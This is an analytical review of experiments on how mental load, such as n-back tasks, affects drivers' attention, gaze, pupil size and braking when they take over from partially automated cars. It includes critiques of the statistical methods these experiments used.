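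Wang and colleagues included takeovers without a task and compared different types of task. They measured load by how much drivers said they felt, rather than by the level of the task, such as 1-back or 2-back, because the same task can be easy for one person and hard for another. However, the experimenters controlled the tasks but not the ratings, and someone who had just had an alarming takeover might well remember the preceding minutes as more demanding. A link between high ratings and poor driving could then arise because bad takeovers raised the ratings, rather than because load made the driving worse.

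Drivers in simulator studies also get far more practice at taking over than drivers on the road. Du and colleagues gave each person eight takeovers, Goodridge and colleagues 20, and Wang and colleagues 21 in a visit of about three hours. Drivers soon learn that a beep signals a problem, and may watch for problems even when they are busy. This practice could hide an effect of load that would appear the first time a request surprised them.

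Varying the order of the conditions spreads this practice evenly across them but does not remove it. Researchers can also add harmless takeover requests. In the Leeds experiment, six of the ten events in each drive were not critical. Two had no lead car, and in four the lead car kept its speed. Drivers could not assume that a car in front was about to brake, and an analysis of event order found no effect. Using only each person's first takeover would reduce the influence of practice further, but would need many more people to collect the same number of takeovers.

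How researchers treat crashes can bias their results. If four drivers have minimum times to collision of 3, 2, 1 and 0 seconds, where 0 is a crash, the average is 1.5 seconds. Leaving out the crash raises the average to 2 seconds and makes the group look safer. Du and colleagues did this by recording minimum time to collision as "NA" after a collision. Goodridge and colleagues removed collisions as invalid responses, along with takeovers in which the driver already had hands on the wheel or reacted impossibly fast. Their 37 drivers should have faced 296 critical events, but the analysis contains 241. If drivers under cognitive load crashed more often, the 55 missing events would include some of the harm from that load.

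All these experiments took place in simulators, but Wang and Zhou's recordings come from real roads. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The most dangerous moment often comes after the driver has started to respond, so an experiment needs to measure what happens after the takeover as well as how long the takeover takes.

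Road data also have gaps. Many of these drivers took over on their own initiative, so there was no request from which to time them. The recordings cover the road, the controls and the car's motion, so researchers can't tell what the driver was thinking about. They also come from cars running openpilot-based software. Users of that software contributed some of the recordings, and they may not drive like everyone else. For now, simulators are the practical way to give some drivers a measured cognitive load and compare them with others.

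### When an experiment finds no effect

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a dangerous effect.

Suppose a mental task delays takeovers by 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels ten metres. If researchers test 20 people with the task and 20 without, and takeover times in each group have a standard deviation of one second, they have only about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 175 people in each group. Most of the experiments described here test the same people with and without the task, which requires far fewer participants because differences in how quickly each driver usually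 takes over cancel out.

The range of effects that fit the data is more informative than a significance test alone. Goodridge and colleagues report 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if their statistical model is right. For example, drivers put their hands on the wheel 0.14 seconds later with the five-second budget than with the three-second one (interval −0.02 to 0.30 seconds). Because the interval includes zero, a conventional test would probably not have found a significant difference. Yet under the model, there was a 97% probability that the longer budget slowed drivers down. A null result is reassuring only if the whole interval lies below any delay that would matter on the road.

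The more tests researchers run, the more likely they are to get a significant result by chance. Wang and colleagues ran 21 tests on takeover time and quality. At the 5% threshold, about one would be expected to come out significant even if none of the effects were real. In their simulator study, Liang and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

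### Several takeovers from each driver

Du and colleagues recorded 640 takeovers from 80 drivers. These provide less evidence than one takeover from each of 640 drivers would, because someone who brakes late once will probably brake late again. Treating repeated measurements from one person as if they came from different people is called pseudo-replication, and it makes results look more certain than they are.

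The size of the problem depends on how alike each person's takeovers are. When comparing separate groups of drivers, a rough guide is

effective sample = total takeovers / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*],

where *m* is the number of takeovers per driver and *r* is the correlation between takeovers by the same driver. With 40 drivers, eight takeovers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 320 takeovers are worth about 71 independent ones. Goodridge and colleagues criticise another 2020 experiment by Du's group on these grounds. It had 102 participants, but the statistical test implied a sample of more than 500.

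Researchers usually deal with this through a mixed-effects model, which, as *Steering through Time* (2026) explains, separates the variation within each participant from the variation between participants. A simple version for takeover time is

time = (β₀ + *u*ⱼ) + (β₁ + *w*ⱼ) × load + error,

where load is 0 without the task and 1 with it. β₀ is the average time without load, and β₁ is the average effect of load. The random intercept *u*ⱼ allows driver *j* to be generally faster or slower than average. The random slope *w*ⱼ allows load to affect that driver more or less than average. If one driver goes from 1.5 to 1.6 seconds under load and another from 2.5 to 3.1, they differ in both.

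Goodridge and colleagues included random intercepts and also random slopes, which let the effect of load differ between drivers. For one measure of where drivers looked after a takeover, that effect varied between people by more than twice its average size. Du and colleagues used only random intercepts, which assumes that load affects everyone equally. If it doesn't, their model understates the uncertainty about the average effect. The significant effects of load they report therefore call for caution, but understated uncertainty cannot explain the non-significant ones.

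## What does cognitive load do to a driver's attention?

Drivers under cognitive load tend to stare straight ahead. Eye trackers measure this as a fall in horizontal gaze dispersion, which is how widely the eyes range from side to side. Researchers usually calculate it as the standard deviation of the horizontal gaze angle. The best evidence from hands-off Level 2 driving comes from the Leeds experiment, which recorded where drivers looked before and after each takeover request.

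### The Leeds experiment

Goodridge and colleagues recruited 41 people and analysed data from 37 of them, aged 22 to 65, all regular drivers. They sat in a Jaguar cab inside a dome, with a moving base and a projected road that covered 300 degrees of their view. A camera system tracked their eyes 60 times a second.

Each person drove twice on a simulated three-lane British motorway. On one drive they did a spoken 2-back whenever the car was driving itself, and on the other they only watched the road. Each drive repeated the same cycle ten times. The driver steered by hand in the middle lane at 70 mph for 30 seconds. The automation then engaged, and the driver took their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. About two minutes later, a tone sounded and a steering-wheel icon changed from green to flashing red. In four of the ten cycles, a car ahead braked at that moment, leaving a time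 budget of three or five seconds.

Traffic flowed steadily in both neighbouring lanes, so there were always vehicles to see in the mirrors. Drivers did the 2-back task only while the car was driving itself, so any difference during the manual driving that followed is a carry-over from the earlier load.

### Fewer looks at the mirrors

In the 30 seconds before a takeover request, gaze dispersion averaged 10.0 degrees when drivers only watched the road and 5.4 degrees when they were also doing the 2-back. The 95% credible interval for the difference was 3.1 to 6.1 degrees, so the drivers' gaze almost certainly narrowed. Gaze maps show that they concentrated on the area around the centre of the road and looked less at the rear-view and door mirrors.

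A drop of 4.6 degrees sounds modest, but a simple case shows what it could mean. Suppose a driver only ever looks straight ahead or at a door mirror 40 degrees to the side. Then

dispersion = 40 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the share of time spent on the mirror. Two seconds of mirror-watching in a 30-second window gives 10.0 degrees. Just over half a second gives 5.4. Real eyes also move around the road ahead, so these are not the Leeds drivers' actual mirror times. Still, a fall of this size is what you would expect if most of the mirror checks had disappeared.

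Drivers' gaze narrowed about twice as much as in earlier studies of manual driving. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that people look around more when the car is steering, so their gaze has more room to narrow. The drivers without a task may also have seemed more attentive than they would normally be, because the experimenters had told them to monitor the road. The study had no 0-back task for comparison, so some of the narrowing may be due to listening and answering.

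Drivers look at their mirrors less while remembering two digits. Nilsson, in a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, attributes this to drivers cancelling glances away from their path that they would otherwise have made. That seems plausible, because looking at the road ahead takes no effort, whereas a driver has to decide to check a mirror, and nothing prompts the decision.

The effect also appears outside the Leeds simulator. Wang and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers under high cognitive load checked their mirrors, instruments and the edges of the scene less often. In their own Level 3 experiment, the number of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) changed with load, as did the number and angle of the jumps between them.

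### Why a fixed gaze can look like good attention

Many driver-monitoring cameras check whether the driver's eyes are on the road, because they are mainly meant to catch drivers looking at a phone. A driver deep in thought easily passes that check. In the simple case above, the driver with no task looks at the road ahead 93% of the time and the loaded driver 98%, so a system that scored attention this way would rate the loaded driver as more attentive.

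A driver under cognitive load loses track of traffic in the adjacent lanes. A motorcycle that is gaining on the car at 10 metres per second and is level with its rear bumper when the takeover request sounds was 150 metres behind 15 seconds earlier. A driver who last checked the mirror then may not have noticed it, or may have dismissed it as too far away to matter. To change lanes safely, this driver must find time to look properly during the takeover, while a driver who checked three seconds before the request only has to confirm what they already know.

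Drivers under cognitive load may pay less attention even to the road ahead, despite looking at it. Electrical recordings from the scalp show a wave called the P300 about a third of a second after a person notices something relevant. In their 2026 paper on pupil size, the Leeds team cite work in which cognitive load weakened this wave when the brake lights of the car in front came on, so the drivers apparently processed the lights less, even if they were looking at them. There are signs of reduced attention in behaviour too. Goodridge and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and He in which drivers under load in Level 2 cars prepared for hazards later.

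These findings don't prove that the narrowing causes crashes. When the car in front brakes, a driver under cognitive load is already looking at it, and the Leeds drivers braked and steered about as well after the 2-back as without it. Nilsson notes that many experiments find that mental tasks impair drivers, yet studies of everyday driving typically find no increase in crash risk. Drivers may choose easier moments to think about something else, or the lost mirror checks may matter only in the rare situations that call for them.

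### A narrow gaze that means something else

Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, also found that drivers' gaze narrowed under load, though probably for a different reason. They tested 102 university students (average age 23) in a simulated Level 3 car. As in the 80-driver study by Du's group, the students did a 1-back or 2-back on a tablet for about 90 seconds before each of eight takeover requests. Some drivers may have taken part in both studies. The time budget was four or seven seconds, and the oncoming lane was either empty or carried 15 vehicles per kilometre.

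The students' gaze was less dispersed during the 2-back than during the 1-back, and they spent less of their time looking at the road. Each difference accounted for about 16% of the variation left unexplained by the model's other factors, which is a large effect for having to remember two patterns instead of one.

These students, however, had to look at a tablet to do the task. Their horizontal gaze spread would be wide if they kept glancing between the tablet and the windscreen, and narrow if they never looked up. A low figure in this study may well mean that the driver was fixed on the screen, whereas in Leeds it meant that the driver was fixed on the road. Pooling the two results would therefore average opposite behaviours. Gaze dispersion can't be interpreted without a second measure, such as eyes-on-road time.

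A wider gaze is not always a good sign, either. After the takeovers, students with a wider gaze tended to rate their own performance slightly lower. The correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, but a negative correlation makes sense if people look around more when they are struggling to understand a scene.

The study also measured heart rate variability, the standard deviation of the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. It was lower during the 2-back, which supports the view that the harder task demanded more thought as well as more looking. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the remaining variation.

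After the takeover request, nothing the researchers measured differed significantly between takeovers that followed a 1-back and those that followed a 2-back, including gaze dispersion, blinking, skin conductance and changes in heart rate. But when students had a time budget of four seconds rather than seven, they blinked less between two and four seconds after the request, and their skin conductance rose higher from about the fifth second to the ninth. So the equipment could detect changes in a driver's state during a takeover. The study had no condition without added load, however, so it can't show that drivers had fully recovered from the n-back, only that they recovered about equally from both versions.

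### Did the analysis count takeovers as people?

Goodridge and colleagues criticise this study for pseudo-replication, citing its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating error. They were specifically questioning the finding that the two time budgets differed by about one blink in 30 seconds.

Du and colleagues report using linear mixed models with participants as random effects to account for repeated measurements, which does not fit the charge that they treated every takeover as independent. The reported degrees of freedom support their account. The students produced 683 usable takeovers, and the design had eight combinations of load, traffic and time budget, so an analysis that treated every takeover as independent would have about 675 degrees of freedom. Estimating a baseline for each driver uses roughly one more per driver.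 The study's second-by-second comparisons imply about 91 drivers, and 675 minus 90 is 585, close to the 586 reported for the load results. Degrees of freedom in the hundreds are normal when a model compares each driver's takeovers with one another.

The p-values may still be somewhat too low, because the paper describes no random slopes, which would let the effect of load vary between drivers, and the Leeds data show that it does vary. The effects on gaze are so strong that they would very likely remain significant in a model with random slopes, but the effect on heart rate variability (p = 0.023) might not.

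The researchers also used a chi-squared test to compare how often students' hearts sped up in takeovers with oncoming traffic (164 of 341) and without it (129 of 342). This test does assume that takeovers are independent, and they were not, so its p-value is unreliable, though oncoming traffic may still affect heart rate.

### What the pupils add

Pupils widen with mental effort as well as in the dark, so their size can be used to check attention regardless of where the driver looks. In *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) analysed the pupils of 38 drivers from the same Leeds experiment, one more than in the takeover analysis. The simulated daylight stayed constant throughout.

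Over the two minutes of automated driving, drivers' pupils averaged 3.83 mm without a task and 4.12 mm with the 2-back. Only three of the 38 drivers had smaller pupils with the 2-back. Fluctuation in pupil size also rose, from 0.20 to 0.24 mm, but less consistently, and the model predicted that almost a fifth of drivers would show no rise or a fall.

Drivers who had been doing the 2-back still had wider pupils after the takeover request. Over the next 11 seconds or so, their pupils averaged 4.14 or 4.15 mm whether or not the car in front braked. Among drivers without a task, the average was 3.86 mm when nothing happened and about 3.93 mm when the car braked, so the emergency widened pupils only in this group.

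Goodridge and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, in which the 2-back had already widened drivers' pupils so much that the braking car could not widen them further. This doesn't explain why the pupils were still wide after the task had ended. The drivers may still have been mentally busy. But they did the 2-back in a separate 35-minute drive, and they may have been more aroused throughout that drive.

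The team also measured how much the pupils widened in response to the request, as they do after any sudden event, by comparing pupil size in the half-second before it with pupil size from 0.3 to 1.8 seconds after it. Pupils that were already large widened less, partly because an unusually large pupil tends to shrink anyway. To correct for that, the researchers subtracted the change seen in pupils of the same size during ordinary monitoring, when no request came. After this correction, each extra millimetre of pupil size before the request still went with a response about 0.27 mm smaller.

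A weak pupil response therefore doesn't mean that a driver failed to notice the request. It didn't predict a slow reaction either, but the drivers could respond by braking, steering or pressing a switch, and the different times those actions take may have hidden a small relationship.

### How long the load lasts after a takeover

The drivers' gaze recovered faster than might be expected from their pupil size. In the first 30 seconds of manual driving after a three-second event, horizontal gaze dispersion averaged 10.6 degrees without a task and 9.8 degrees after the 2-back. The interval for the difference ran from 1.9 degrees narrower to 0.3 degrees wider after the 2-back. The estimated chance of some narrowing was about 90%, but the average effect was a sixth of what it had been before the takeover request. It was also no larger than the effect of the event's length, as dispersion was about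 0.9 degrees lower after a five-second event than after a three-second one.

The effect varied widely between drivers, however, with a standard deviation 2.3 times its average size. Some drivers' gaze stayed about two degrees narrower after the 2-back, while others showed no change. If the effect follows a bell curve, roughly a third of drivers would look around more widely after the 2-back than without it, and a few drivers' gaze would narrow by as much as four degrees. That is nearly as much narrowing while driving by hand as the average driver showed while the car was driving.

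Older drivers were more likely to be affected, which fits with evidence that deliberate control of attention weakens with age. But age accounted for only 10% of the variation between drivers, too little for a carmaker to predict from a driver's age who will keep staring ahead. The 10% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, and with 37 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.6.

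The timing is clearer for vertical gaze, because the pupil paper splits it into stages. In the ten seconds before a takeover request, the 2-back reduced the vertical spread of gaze by 1.0 degree. The difference was 0.5 degrees in the following 11 seconds and 0.1 degrees in the nine seconds after that, where the interval included zero.

The first drop in the gap may be only arithmetic, rather than the start of a recovery. After a request, all the drivers looked down at the dashboard more, probably to check whether the automation was still on. These extra glances add to the variance of gaze, which is the square of the standard deviation, and so they shrink the gap between the two groups' standard deviations. For the harmless requests, the spread without a task rose from 3.4 to 5.2 degrees. Adding the same variance to the loaded drivers' 2.4 degrees gives 4.6, which narrows the gap from 1.0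 to 0.6 degrees without any recovery. The same calculation for the last stage gives a gap of over 0.5 degrees, but Goodridge and colleagues found a gap of only 0.1. The data are therefore consistent with loaded drivers scanning as narrowly as before for the first ten seconds or so, which is longer than most of the time budgets in takeover experiments, and with most of them recovering soon afterwards.

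Other researchers report much longer effects. Wang and colleagues cite *Cognitive load and task switching in drivers* (Xu, Fard and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that harm from cognitive load can last up to five minutes after a takeover. Five minutes is the longest duration rather than the usual one, and Wang and colleagues don't say how the harm was measured or how many drivers were affected for that long. The Leeds experiment can't show whether effects last that long, because the automation took over again after about 30 seconds of manual driving.

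Poor driving after a takeover may also have little to do with load. An earlier study by Fard's group at RMIT University in Melbourne compared drivers who had worked, been entertained or rested while the car drove itself. According to RMIT's *Driverless cars are no place to relax, new study shows*, all three activities led to a period of worse driving. Resting puts little load on working memory, so at least some of any long-lasting effect probably comes from having been out of the loop. To isolate the effect of load, an experiment would have to measure driving for several minutes after an n-back task and after a period of watching the road.

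A previous task can still occupy a driver's mind without affecting their eye movements. Someone who breaks off an email to drive may keep composing it in their head, which psychologists call attention residue. *Will drivers cognitively disengage from previous tasks following scheduled takeovers?* (2026) investigated what makes this more likely when drivers take over from a Level 3 car at a planned moment. Interviews suggested nine possible factors, and the researchers tested six of them in an experiment with easy and demanding driving. Three reliably predicted how much residue drivers reported: their motivation in the situation, how prone they were to mind-wandering at the wheel, and how demanding the driving was.

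Drivers reported their own thoughts, so the study can't show whether the residue made them drive worse. But the finding does raise doubt about using the n-back to represent everyday tasks. Drivers have no reason to keep thinking about random digits once the test is over. An unfinished email or an argument on the phone could stay in mind for much longer, so n-back experiments may underestimate how much load remains when drivers take over.

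## Do loaded drivers brake later or worse?

When the car in front braked, the Leeds drivers responded about as soon and as hard after the 2-back as they did after only watching the road. Goodridge and colleagues measured the response and the driving that followed in five ways, and the 2-back had no consistent effect on four of the measures. The time budget affected all four, although the evidence is a little weaker for how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel.

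| Measure | 3-second budget, no task | 5-second budget, no task | Change with the 2-back at 3 seconds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake reaction time | 1.16 s | 1.28 s | −0.01 s (−0.11 to +0.10) |
| Hands-on time | 1.29 s | 1.43 s | −0.03 s (−0.17 to +0.13) |
| Mean deceleration | 3.2 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² | −0.3 m/s² (−0.8 to +0.3) |
| Standard deviation of lane position | 0.36 m | 0.25 m | −0.01 m (−0.10 to +0.11) |

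The changes in seconds and metres are calculations from the coefficients in the paper, which gives them on a logarithmic scale.

### How tight is the null result?

The paper's model treats each brake time as a fixed 0.457 seconds, for things like moving the foot, plus a variable part that the task and the time budget can stretch or shrink. In the three-second event without a task, the variable part averages 1.156 − 0.457 = 0.699 seconds. The coefficient for the 2-back is −0.018, so the calculated change is

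0.699 × (e^−0.018 − 1) = −0.013 seconds.

The coefficient's interval is −0.167 to 0.132, which by the same calculation means braking between 0.11 seconds faster and 0.10 seconds slower. As a check, I used the coefficient for the longer time budget (0.167) in the calculation and got a brake time of 1.28 seconds, which matches the paper.

So the 2-back probably delayed the average driver by a tenth of a second at most, and may not have delayed them at all. A delay of that length would shrink the gap to the car in front by only about 70 centimetres more before the driver brakes. The driver's car covers three metres in that time at 70 mph, but the car in front is moving too.

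Goodridge and colleagues also tested whether load does more harm when time is short, and found no sign of it in the brake times. In their model, drivers with the five-second budget braked about 0.06 seconds sooner after the 2-back than without it, and the difference between the two events could easily be chance.

The results for vehicle control are much less precise. The 2-back could have made the car wander up to 10 centimetres more or less, on a baseline of 36. The Leeds data therefore can't rule out an effect as large as the eight or nine centimetres that Zeeb and colleagues found after reading or watching a video, although the two studies measured wandering differently. Drivers may also have braked up to a quarter more gently after the 2-back. The model gives an 83% probability that they braked at least slightly more gently, which could mean that they were calmer or less prepared.

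The excluded collisions are a bigger problem, because an unknown number of the 55 critical events missing from the analysis were crashes. If the lead car in the three-second event braked to a stop, a driver who stayed in the lane and started braking more than about 1.7 seconds late would have hit it, even when braking at 8 m/s². The cut-off would be later if the lead car eased off sooner, but either way the slowest responses were the most likely to end in a crash and be excluded. If cognitive load makes a few drivers respond very late and leaves most unaffected, this analysis could miss the effect.

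### The one interaction

Average sideways acceleration, the fifth measure, was lower after the 2-back than without the task in the event with a three-second budget (0.21 vs. 0.26 m/s²), but higher in the event with a five-second budget (0.26 vs. 0.21 m/s²). Under the model, there is a 99% probability that the effect of load differed between the events.

Goodridge and colleagues suggest that in the more urgent event, drivers who had been watching the road tried to swerve, while drivers who had been doing the 2-back were content to brake. They suggest that in the less urgent event, the 2-back delayed the decision about what to do, so drivers had to steer more sharply later.

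This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known, and it needs a separate explanation for each event. The second also requires a delay that does not appear in the brake times. The result could also be due to chance. If there were no true interaction between load and time budget on any of the five measures, and the measures were independent, there would still be about a one in nine chance of a result this clear on at least one measure.

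The effect is also tiny. A difference of 0.05 m/s² averaged over 30 seconds is equivalent to one second at 1.5 m/s², so a few extra lane changes could produce it. Counting the lane changes in each condition would be a simple test of this explanation. Until someone does that or repeats the result, the explanation is best treated as a hypothesis.

### What the time budget changes

Drivers responded faster when they had less time, as they do in most takeover experiments, but the difference at Leeds was unusually small. Two extra seconds delayed braking by 0.13 seconds, or about 0.06 seconds for each extra second. Goodridge and colleagues cite two reviews with much higher estimates of the delay per extra second, 0.33 seconds for Level 3 systems (Gold et al., 2018) and 0.27 seconds for Levels 2 to 4 together (McDonald et al., 2019).

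The most likely reason is that the Leeds drivers were supervising, so they were already facing the road and had little to put away. In a Level 3 car, a driver with plenty of time can finish a sentence, put the phone away and look around before doing anything. The events also differed. In a scene like the crashed cars in Radlmayr and colleagues' experiment, a longer time budget means the obstacle is further away. At Leeds, the lead car was always 25 metres ahead when the request sounded, and only its braking differed.

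Even at the higher estimates, drivers use up less than a third of any extra time. If they respond 0.3 seconds later for each extra second, a driver who gets ten seconds instead of five will respond 1.5 seconds later but still have 3.5 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

Drivers usually take over more gently with that extra time. At Leeds, their average deceleration was 1.5 m/s² lower with the longer time budget (interval 1.1 to 1.9). With the shorter budget, the lead car braked almost three times as hard, so drivers had to brake harder to avoid it, and their harder braking doesn't show that they drove badly. The lead car's braking is a weaker explanation for their extra wandering in the lane, though some of that may come from drivers who changed lanes to get round the car.

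Time budget may matter more when a driver is looking away from the road. Goodridge and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Wan and Wu in which some of the harmful effects of a short time budget were worse when drivers had been reading, typing or watching videos. Those tasks took drivers' eyes off the road, so the result does not contradict the Leeds finding.

### Why braking may need little thought

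As a driver closes in on the car ahead, its image on the driver's retina grows. Psychologists call this looming. The image grows, relative to its size, at a rate of

closing speed / gap,

which is one divided by the time to collision. If the gap is 20 metres and the driver is closing at 4 metres per second, the image is growing by 20% per second. The driver does not have to work out either number, because the growth is directly visible.

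Goodridge and colleagues argue that this is why the 2-back did so little. Insects, birds and mammals all have visual systems primed to detect looming, and some of the brain structures involved lie below the cortex and help prepare a fast response. Drivers have also braked for cars in front thousands of times. If the response has become automatic, it should not need the working memory that the 2-back fills, as the cognitive control hypothesis predicts.

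Evidence for the role of looming also comes from real driving. Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, cite recordings of crashes and near-crashes in manual driving, in which most drivers reacted within a second of the growth rate reaching about 20% per second.

But looming alone can't explain when the Leeds drivers braked. Given the starting gap and the lead car's deceleration, the car's image would have been growing by 20% per second after 0.8 seconds in the more urgent event and after 2.1 seconds in the other. If drivers had waited for the same amount of looming each time, their brake times would have differed by more than a second, but they differed by only 0.13 seconds. In the less urgent event, drivers braked when the image was growing by only about 11% per second. The takeover request sounded when the lead car started to brake, so the tone probably prompted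 many drivers to brake.

Braking at a tone may not need much working memory either, so the main idea could still hold. But the Leeds drivers had a car only 0.8 seconds ahead of them at 70 mph and an alarm that sounded at exactly the right time. A driver who is thinking about something else could do well under those conditions and still miss a hazard that arrives without a warning.

*When Takeovers Require Cognitive Control*, a preprint about a simulator study on urban roads, suggests that takeover requests hide the effects of cognitive load because drivers don't have to anticipate hazards themselves. In the study, drivers had to decide when to respond to hazards such as crossing pedestrians and oncoming vehicles, sometimes while doing a 2-back task. Load mattered most when the hazard was less noticeable, such as a pedestrian gradually approaching the road. It also did more harm when the car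 was partly driving itself than in manual driving.

An experiment by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues suggests the same. Drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking lead car, but often failed to react when the automation broke down at low speed. Because all the drivers had a secondary task, the experiment can't show how much of the failure was due to load. It does show that a driver's quick response to a braking car is a poor guide to how they will handle a less obvious problem.

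### Do loaded drivers crash more?

The Leeds paper left out collisions, so it can't be used to answer this question. An earlier experiment in the same simulator counted them. In *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017) tested 75 drivers of a simulated Level 2 car in five groups of 15. Two groups had a clear view, one with no task and the other with a spoken n-back. For the other three, simulated fog partly or completely hid the view while the car drove itself.

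In this car, a flashing yellow symbol indicated that the automation was uncertain, but the car did not ask drivers to take over. They had to watch the road and decide whether to step in. In two of the six events, the car in front braked at 5 m/s² three seconds after the symbol started flashing. A driver who did nothing would hit it another three seconds later.

In the first of these critical events, five of the 15 drivers without a task crashed, compared with four of the 15 who had been doing the n-back. Nobody in either group crashed in the second. This is very weak evidence that mental load does not make drivers crash into braking cars. A rough 95% interval for the difference in crash rates in the first event runs from 39 percentage points lower with the n-back to 26 points higher. The task, which Louw and colleagues describe as a 1-back, was also easy, because drivers only had to repeat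 the last number they had heard.

In their second paper, on timing, drivers who had been doing the n-back switched off the automation 4.11 seconds after the alert on average, and those without a task after 3.70 seconds. Yet the two groups started to avoid the lead car at almost the same time, after 4.93 and 4.95 seconds. Drivers with a clear view and no task were the most likely to take control before the lead car braked. The researchers tested the five groups together rather than this pair, so the 0.4-second difference could be chance. Still, the results suggest that the n-back made drivers less likely to act early without slowing their response to the danger.

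Drivers also braked or steered more abruptly when the situation was more urgent, and this pattern looked similar in all the groups. Louw and colleagues therefore argue against treating an abrupt manoeuvre as a bad one. In their view, a driver who brakes hard because a crash is close is responding appropriately but started too late.

The timing analysis excluded 26 of the 150 cases, often because the car had skidded or the researchers could not tell when the driver meant to steer. Based on the crash counts in the two papers, the excluded cases appear to include seven of the 23 crashes, among them all four from the second critical event.

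Experience made a much clearer difference than the n-back. Across all five groups, crashes fell from 19 in the first critical event to four in the second. Everyone also did a manual drive, and three-quarters of the crashes in the timing analysis involved people who had done the automated drive first. Goodridge and colleagues' drivers each had up to eight critical events, so their averages may describe drivers who had largely learned what to do. The order of events made no difference in their analysis, but it excluded collisions and so could not have shown a fall in crashes.

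Louw and colleagues recommend that cars direct drivers' attention to a hazard at least six seconds before a crash, but that looks more like a minimum than a safe amount. Their drivers had six seconds, and a quarter of them crashed the first time. Some of these drivers had been unable to see the road, but a third of those with a clear view and no task also crashed.

### Losing the chance to act early

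Good drivers often respond to a hazard before it fully develops. He, DeGuzman and Donmez quote a definition of anticipatory driving as recognising familiar traffic situations from their cues and positioning the car for what will probably happen next. For example, a driver sees a car closing fast on a slow lorry in the next lane, expects the car to pull out, and moves a foot over the brake before it does.

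Mental load seems more likely to do harm when drivers have a chance to anticipate trouble before the takeover request, as it did when it delayed the preparations of Sun and He's drivers. Their result and the Leeds one can both be right because the two experiments measured different things. At Leeds, the lead car held a steady speed and then braked without warning, so drivers had nothing to anticipate. Brake reaction time is also measured from the request, so it doesn't show whether a driver saw trouble coming five seconds earlier.

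Anticipating a hazard can easily save a driver more time than reacting to it quickly. If anticipation saves one second, losing that second is a delay ten times as long as the largest that the Leeds interval allows. Drivers in the Leeds experiment could not anticipate the hazard, so the experiment did not measure this loss.

Real cars would also behave differently, because Goodridge and colleagues turned off forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking to measure the drivers alone. Many Level 2 cars have both, and the warning typically sounds when a collision is 3 to 3.5 seconds away. Both systems are meant for rear-end conflicts, where the 2-back did little harm. They help less when a driver has to notice that the car beside them is about to change lanes.

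## Is the harm greater when drivers must steer or change lanes?

Mental load seems to do more harm when drivers have to steer than when they only have to brake. But only one of the main experiments compared the two directly, and its drivers were reading rather than doing an n-back task.

The reason to expect a difference is the cognitive control hypothesis, which says that cognitive load impairs the parts of driving that rely on cognitive control but not the automatic parts. Engstrom, Markkula and Victor (2017) proposed it in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance* to explain why studies of manual driving disagreed.

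### What the hypothesis predicts

Cognitive control is the set of higher-level mental resources that people need for new tasks, or for tasks in which the same signal requires different responses at different times. A response becomes automatic when someone has practised it a great deal and the signal always requires that response. Braking when the car ahead grows larger in the windscreen meets both conditions. Responding to a blocked lane requires cognitive control because the driver may have to move left, move right, slow down first or stay put, depending on the gaps in traffic.

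Engstrom and colleagues reviewed the experiments on manual driving and found that cognitive load consistently impaired unpractised or variable tasks, but left automatic tasks unaffected and sometimes improved them. However, they were reinterpreting existing results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

In a later paper on braking, Engström, Markkula and colleagues describe an experiment in which load affected responses to the Detection Response Task but not to pedestrians who suddenly appeared. They also describe an experiment in which an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. Load did not delay responses the first time this happened, when drivers were not expecting it. They knew of no study with realistic hazards in which load had slowed braking in response to unexpected looming.

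Goodridge and colleagues extend the hypothesis to takeovers but leave open whether it applies there. The Leeds drivers braked about as well after the 2-back as without it, which fits one half of the hypothesis. The other half predicts that load should harm actions drivers rarely practise, such as moving to the lane shown on a roadside sign in manual driving. Goodridge and colleagues argue that changing lanes straight after supervising an automated car is similarly unfamiliar, so load should harm that too.

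Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios*, separated takeovers in which drivers had to change lanes from those in which they had to stay in their lane round a curve. Their 40 students took over with an obstacle or a bend 100 metres ahead, at 35 mph in town or 60 mph on a highway. When changing lanes, the students drove more harshly and came closer to a collision on the highway than in town. On curves, they drove more smoothly on the highway, where the bends were gentler. Every student did the same 2-back on a tablet, so the experiment did not test the effect of load, but it does show that results from one kind of steering may not hold for the other.

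### Reading, proofreading and a gust of wind

*Why is steering not the same as braking?* (Zeeb and colleagues, 2017) directly compares steering and braking takeovers, using data from 95 drivers in Daimler's moving simulator. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway while 79 of the drivers read on a tablet and the other 16 had no task. Before one takeover the readers only read a text, and before another they proofread a text, calling out spelling mistakes that appeared about once every 25 words. Half of the readers held the tablet and half had it mounted in the car, and the averages here combine both groups.

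Each driver faced two time-critical events. In one, a vehicle cut in and braked hard. In the other, a gust of wind pushed the car sideways on a curve, so the driver had to steer to stay in the lane.

| Measure | No task | Reading | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust: first steering | 1.98 s | 2.39 s | 2.66 s |
| Gust: furthest from lane centre | 0.83 m | 1.06 m | 1.28 m |
| Cut-in: first braking | 2.83 s | 3.06 s | 2.98 s |
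| Cut-in: smallest distance to vehicle ahead | 11.1 m | 9.2 m | 10.2 m |

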